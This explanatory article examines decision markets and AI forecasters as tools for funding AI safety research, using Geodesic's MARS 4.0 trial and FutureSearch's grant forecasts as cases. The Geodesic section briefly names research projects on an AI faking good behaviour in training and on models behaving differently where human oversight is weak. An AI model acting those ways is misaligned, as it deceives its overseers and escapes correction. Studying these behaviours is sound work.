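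A funder without evidence of its own could pay an adviser a share of the benefit from a good decision, then ask the traders to predict the adviser's opinion. It could instead reward two people for giving matching reports, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. In both cases, neither the adviser nor the pair may collude with the traders.

Like the rule that scores traders against a market's final forecast, this method assumes that the traders and the reviewer make different errors. In a small field they probably share some, and the funder could then mistake a fashionable opinion for confirmation. Traders also have no reason to reveal a flaw they expect the reviewer to miss.

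### Geodesic's trial

Geodesic ran its decision market on Manifold in the autumn of 2025 to choose projects for MARS 4.0, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers in Cambridge, England. Geodesic believed this was the first public use of futarchy to choose specific research projects. The nine proposals were in three groups, each with its own mentor or mentors, and Geodesic would choose one project from each group.

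Geodesic used the average price of contracts on five measures. Research was due to start on December 1, 2025, so the rules imply these final dates:

| Measure | Latest date for the outcome |
|---|---|
| A post on the forum LessWrong within six months gets at least 50 upvotes in its first month | July 1, 2026 |
| The post gets at least 150 upvotes in its first month | July 1, 2026 |
| A paper appears on the preprint site arXiv within nine months | September 1, 2026 |
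| One of three leading machine-learning conferences accepts the paper within six months | March 1, 2027 |
| The paper gets at least 10 citations within a year | September 1, 2027 |

JasonB, who organised the markets, announced the three winners. One project tests whether an AI model that fakes good behaviour during training keeps its original goals. Another tests whether language models can monitor their own internal predictions, and the third tests whether models learn which tasks humans can oversee well and behave differently on the rest. Manifold cancelled the trades on the other six projects. The announcement doesn't include the number of traders or how close the contests were.

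A reader asked whether Geodesic would choose some projects at random. JasonB replied that it wouldn't, because the options were similar, the market would determine the choice, and the mentors were trading. Two of these reasons follow Hanson's advice and make the private-review problem less likely, but they don't remove the incentive to steer the choice. A mentor with a favourite project could bet against its rivals and get a refund when those projects weren't chosen, although the use of play money limited what anyone could gain.

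The lack of randomisation also limits what the trial can show about whether traders chose well. The trial will show how the three winning projects did against their prices, but not how the six rejected projects would have done with the same support. If all three winners do well, the rejected projects might have done well too. At most 15 outcomes can be compared with prices, and they aren't independent, since a project that produces no paper fails one measure and voids two others.

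That last rule could also have led Geodesic to choose the wrong project. Bailey pointed out that contracts on acceptance and citations were void if no paper appeared, so their prices estimated success among projects that did produce one. Suppose two projects have these prices on the three measures for papers:

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| A paper appears | 80% | 20% |
| A conference accepts it, if it appears | 50% | 100% |
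| It gets 10 citations, if it appears | 50% | 100% |
| Average used to choose | 60% | 73% |
| Overall chance of an accepted paper | 40% | 20% |

Project B would win, although A is twice as likely to produce an accepted paper. Geodesic confirmed this and said it had wanted a total that people could calculate quickly. It thought such a case was unlikely because most small teams could write some sort of paper in nine months. Multiplying each conditional price by the chance that a paper appears would have solved the problem.

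The measures also have little to do with how much a project reduces any risk. Upvotes and citations partly reflect a topic's popularity, so a decision market built on them may lead a funder to favor popular topics even if every price is accurate. Another commenter worried that regular use of such measures would encourage people to game the forum's voting. Geodesic answered that votes were only a way to compare projects and that it would void any market where someone had seriously manipulated the measure. It claimed only that the measures were good enough for the experiment, not that they were the best measures of research.

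A smaller test came closer to measuring effects. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets that a blogger opened on randomised experiments he would perform on himself. He carried out two of the experiments and scored the prices against the results. The figure in the title means that the evidence should multiply the odds in favour of futarchy by about 1.8, but he calls his calculation very bad statistical practice.

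### Proposals that change the price of refusal

Some cryptocurrency projects use decision markets to allocate money from a shared fund, with the price of their own token as the measure of success. Traders price the token once assuming a proposal passes and once assuming it fails. If the first price is higher, the proposal passes and the fund pays.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that a proposer can push a token's price conditional on the proposal passing above its price conditional on failing, without creating enough value to justify the difference. For example, a large holder could threaten to sell all her tokens if her proposal fails. This lowers the price conditional on failing, so the proposal looks valuable even if it does nothing useful. The post concludes that futarchy can't yet run safely without people to review the proposals.

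Applicants for AI safety grants could do something similar. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of success without a grant and 50% with one. If the applicant announces that she will abandon the work unless the funder pays, the chance without a grant drops to zero and the apparent gain from funding grows from 10 points to 50. If she means it, the prices are accurate and the grant would make that much difference. A randomised draw wouldn't help, because her threat has lowered the project's actual chance of success without a grant. Somebody at the funder has to decide whether to reward the threat.

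### AI forecasts at three funding levels

AI forecasters can estimate a grant's effect without a market. In 2026, FutureSearch used its AI forecaster on 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking funding on July 31. An employee of FutureSearch, which sells the forecaster, published the results and disclosed the affiliation at the start of the post.

The AI forecaster estimated each project's chance of success if a particular donor gave nothing, part of the request or the full amount. Other donors might still contribute in each case. FutureSearch designed the method to avoid treating the donation as evidence that a careful donor had found the project promising. The donation's effect is the right thing to estimate, but the estimate depends on the AI's judgement about what would happen without the donation.

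A project would count as a success if, by the end of 2028, specified outsiders had taken a publicly documented action that was based on its new work and required significant commitment. For ControlAI, a campaign group, at least 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States would have to support its statements. For AI Safety Camp, a training programme, recognised safety organisations would have to adopt two of its outputs. The table lists ten of the 18 results in order of total gain.

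| Project | Full request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full request | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 | Rank by gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 | 6 |
| Evitable | $1.49 million | 57% | 83% | 26 | 1.7 | 13 |
| Apart Research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 22 | 2.7 | 7 |
| Token taxes | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 5.7 | 4 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $400,000 | 38% | 55% | 17 | 4.3 | 5 |
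| Thane Ruthenis | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | 13 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Abram Demski | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 | 2 |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20.0 | 1 |
| Forethought | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 | 18 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 | 17 |

The two rankings are very different. ControlAI has the largest total gain, but AI Safety Camp gains more than six times as much per dollar. A donor with $1 million could fund ControlAI, or fund AI Safety Camp, Demski, Ruthenis and the token-tax project in full and have $236,000 left. The gains for those four add up to 55 points, compared with 31 for ControlAI.

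However, FutureSearch warns that a percentage point of probability isn't worth the same in every row. ControlAI would still be the better use of a dollar if its outcome were worth more than about 6.5 times as much as AI Safety Camp's. Someone who thinks international regulation is the best hope of preventing a catastrophe could easily believe that.

The size of the grant matters too. The first $50,000 for Ruthenis, an independent researcher, adds 8 points, and the next $150,000 adds only 5. A donor with $50,000 would therefore get 16 points per $100,000 by funding him, close to the figure for AI Safety Camp.

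The gains also depend on where FutureSearch set the threshold for success. Suppose a campaign expects 200 signatures without a grant and 260 with one, with a typical error of 50 either way. At a threshold of 250, the grant raises the chance of success from about 16% to 58%, a gain of 42 points. At a threshold of 150, the same grant raises it from 84% to 99%, a gain of about 15 points. Asking how many signatures the grant would add avoids this problem, but the funder would still have to compare signatures with research papers.

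FutureSearch's explanations of its forecasts are probably as useful to a funder as the numbers. It attributes Timaeus's small gain to its merger into a larger organisation that has already raised a lot of money. It also notes that Demski already had $100,000 on the way, and that ControlAI had only about 120 to 130 qualifying supporters, fewer than it claimed. A funder couldn't have learned any of this from a price alone. But FutureSearch didn't contact the applicants, and it lowered many of its estimates on the grounds that governments and AI companies rarely credit outside groups in public. If that is wrong, many of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

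A decision market covering the same choices would need 54 contracts, one for each project at each funding level, and the exchange would cancel at least 36 of them. The AI forecaster is much cheaper, but its estimates for funding levels that don't happen also can't be checked. At most 18 of the 54 forecasts can be compared with a result, so even a good score wouldn't show that the estimated gains were right.

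A funder could test the gains by funding a random selection of proposals it considers about equally good, then recording how the funded and unfunded projects do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60%, it would have to follow roughly 95 projects with grants and 95 without.
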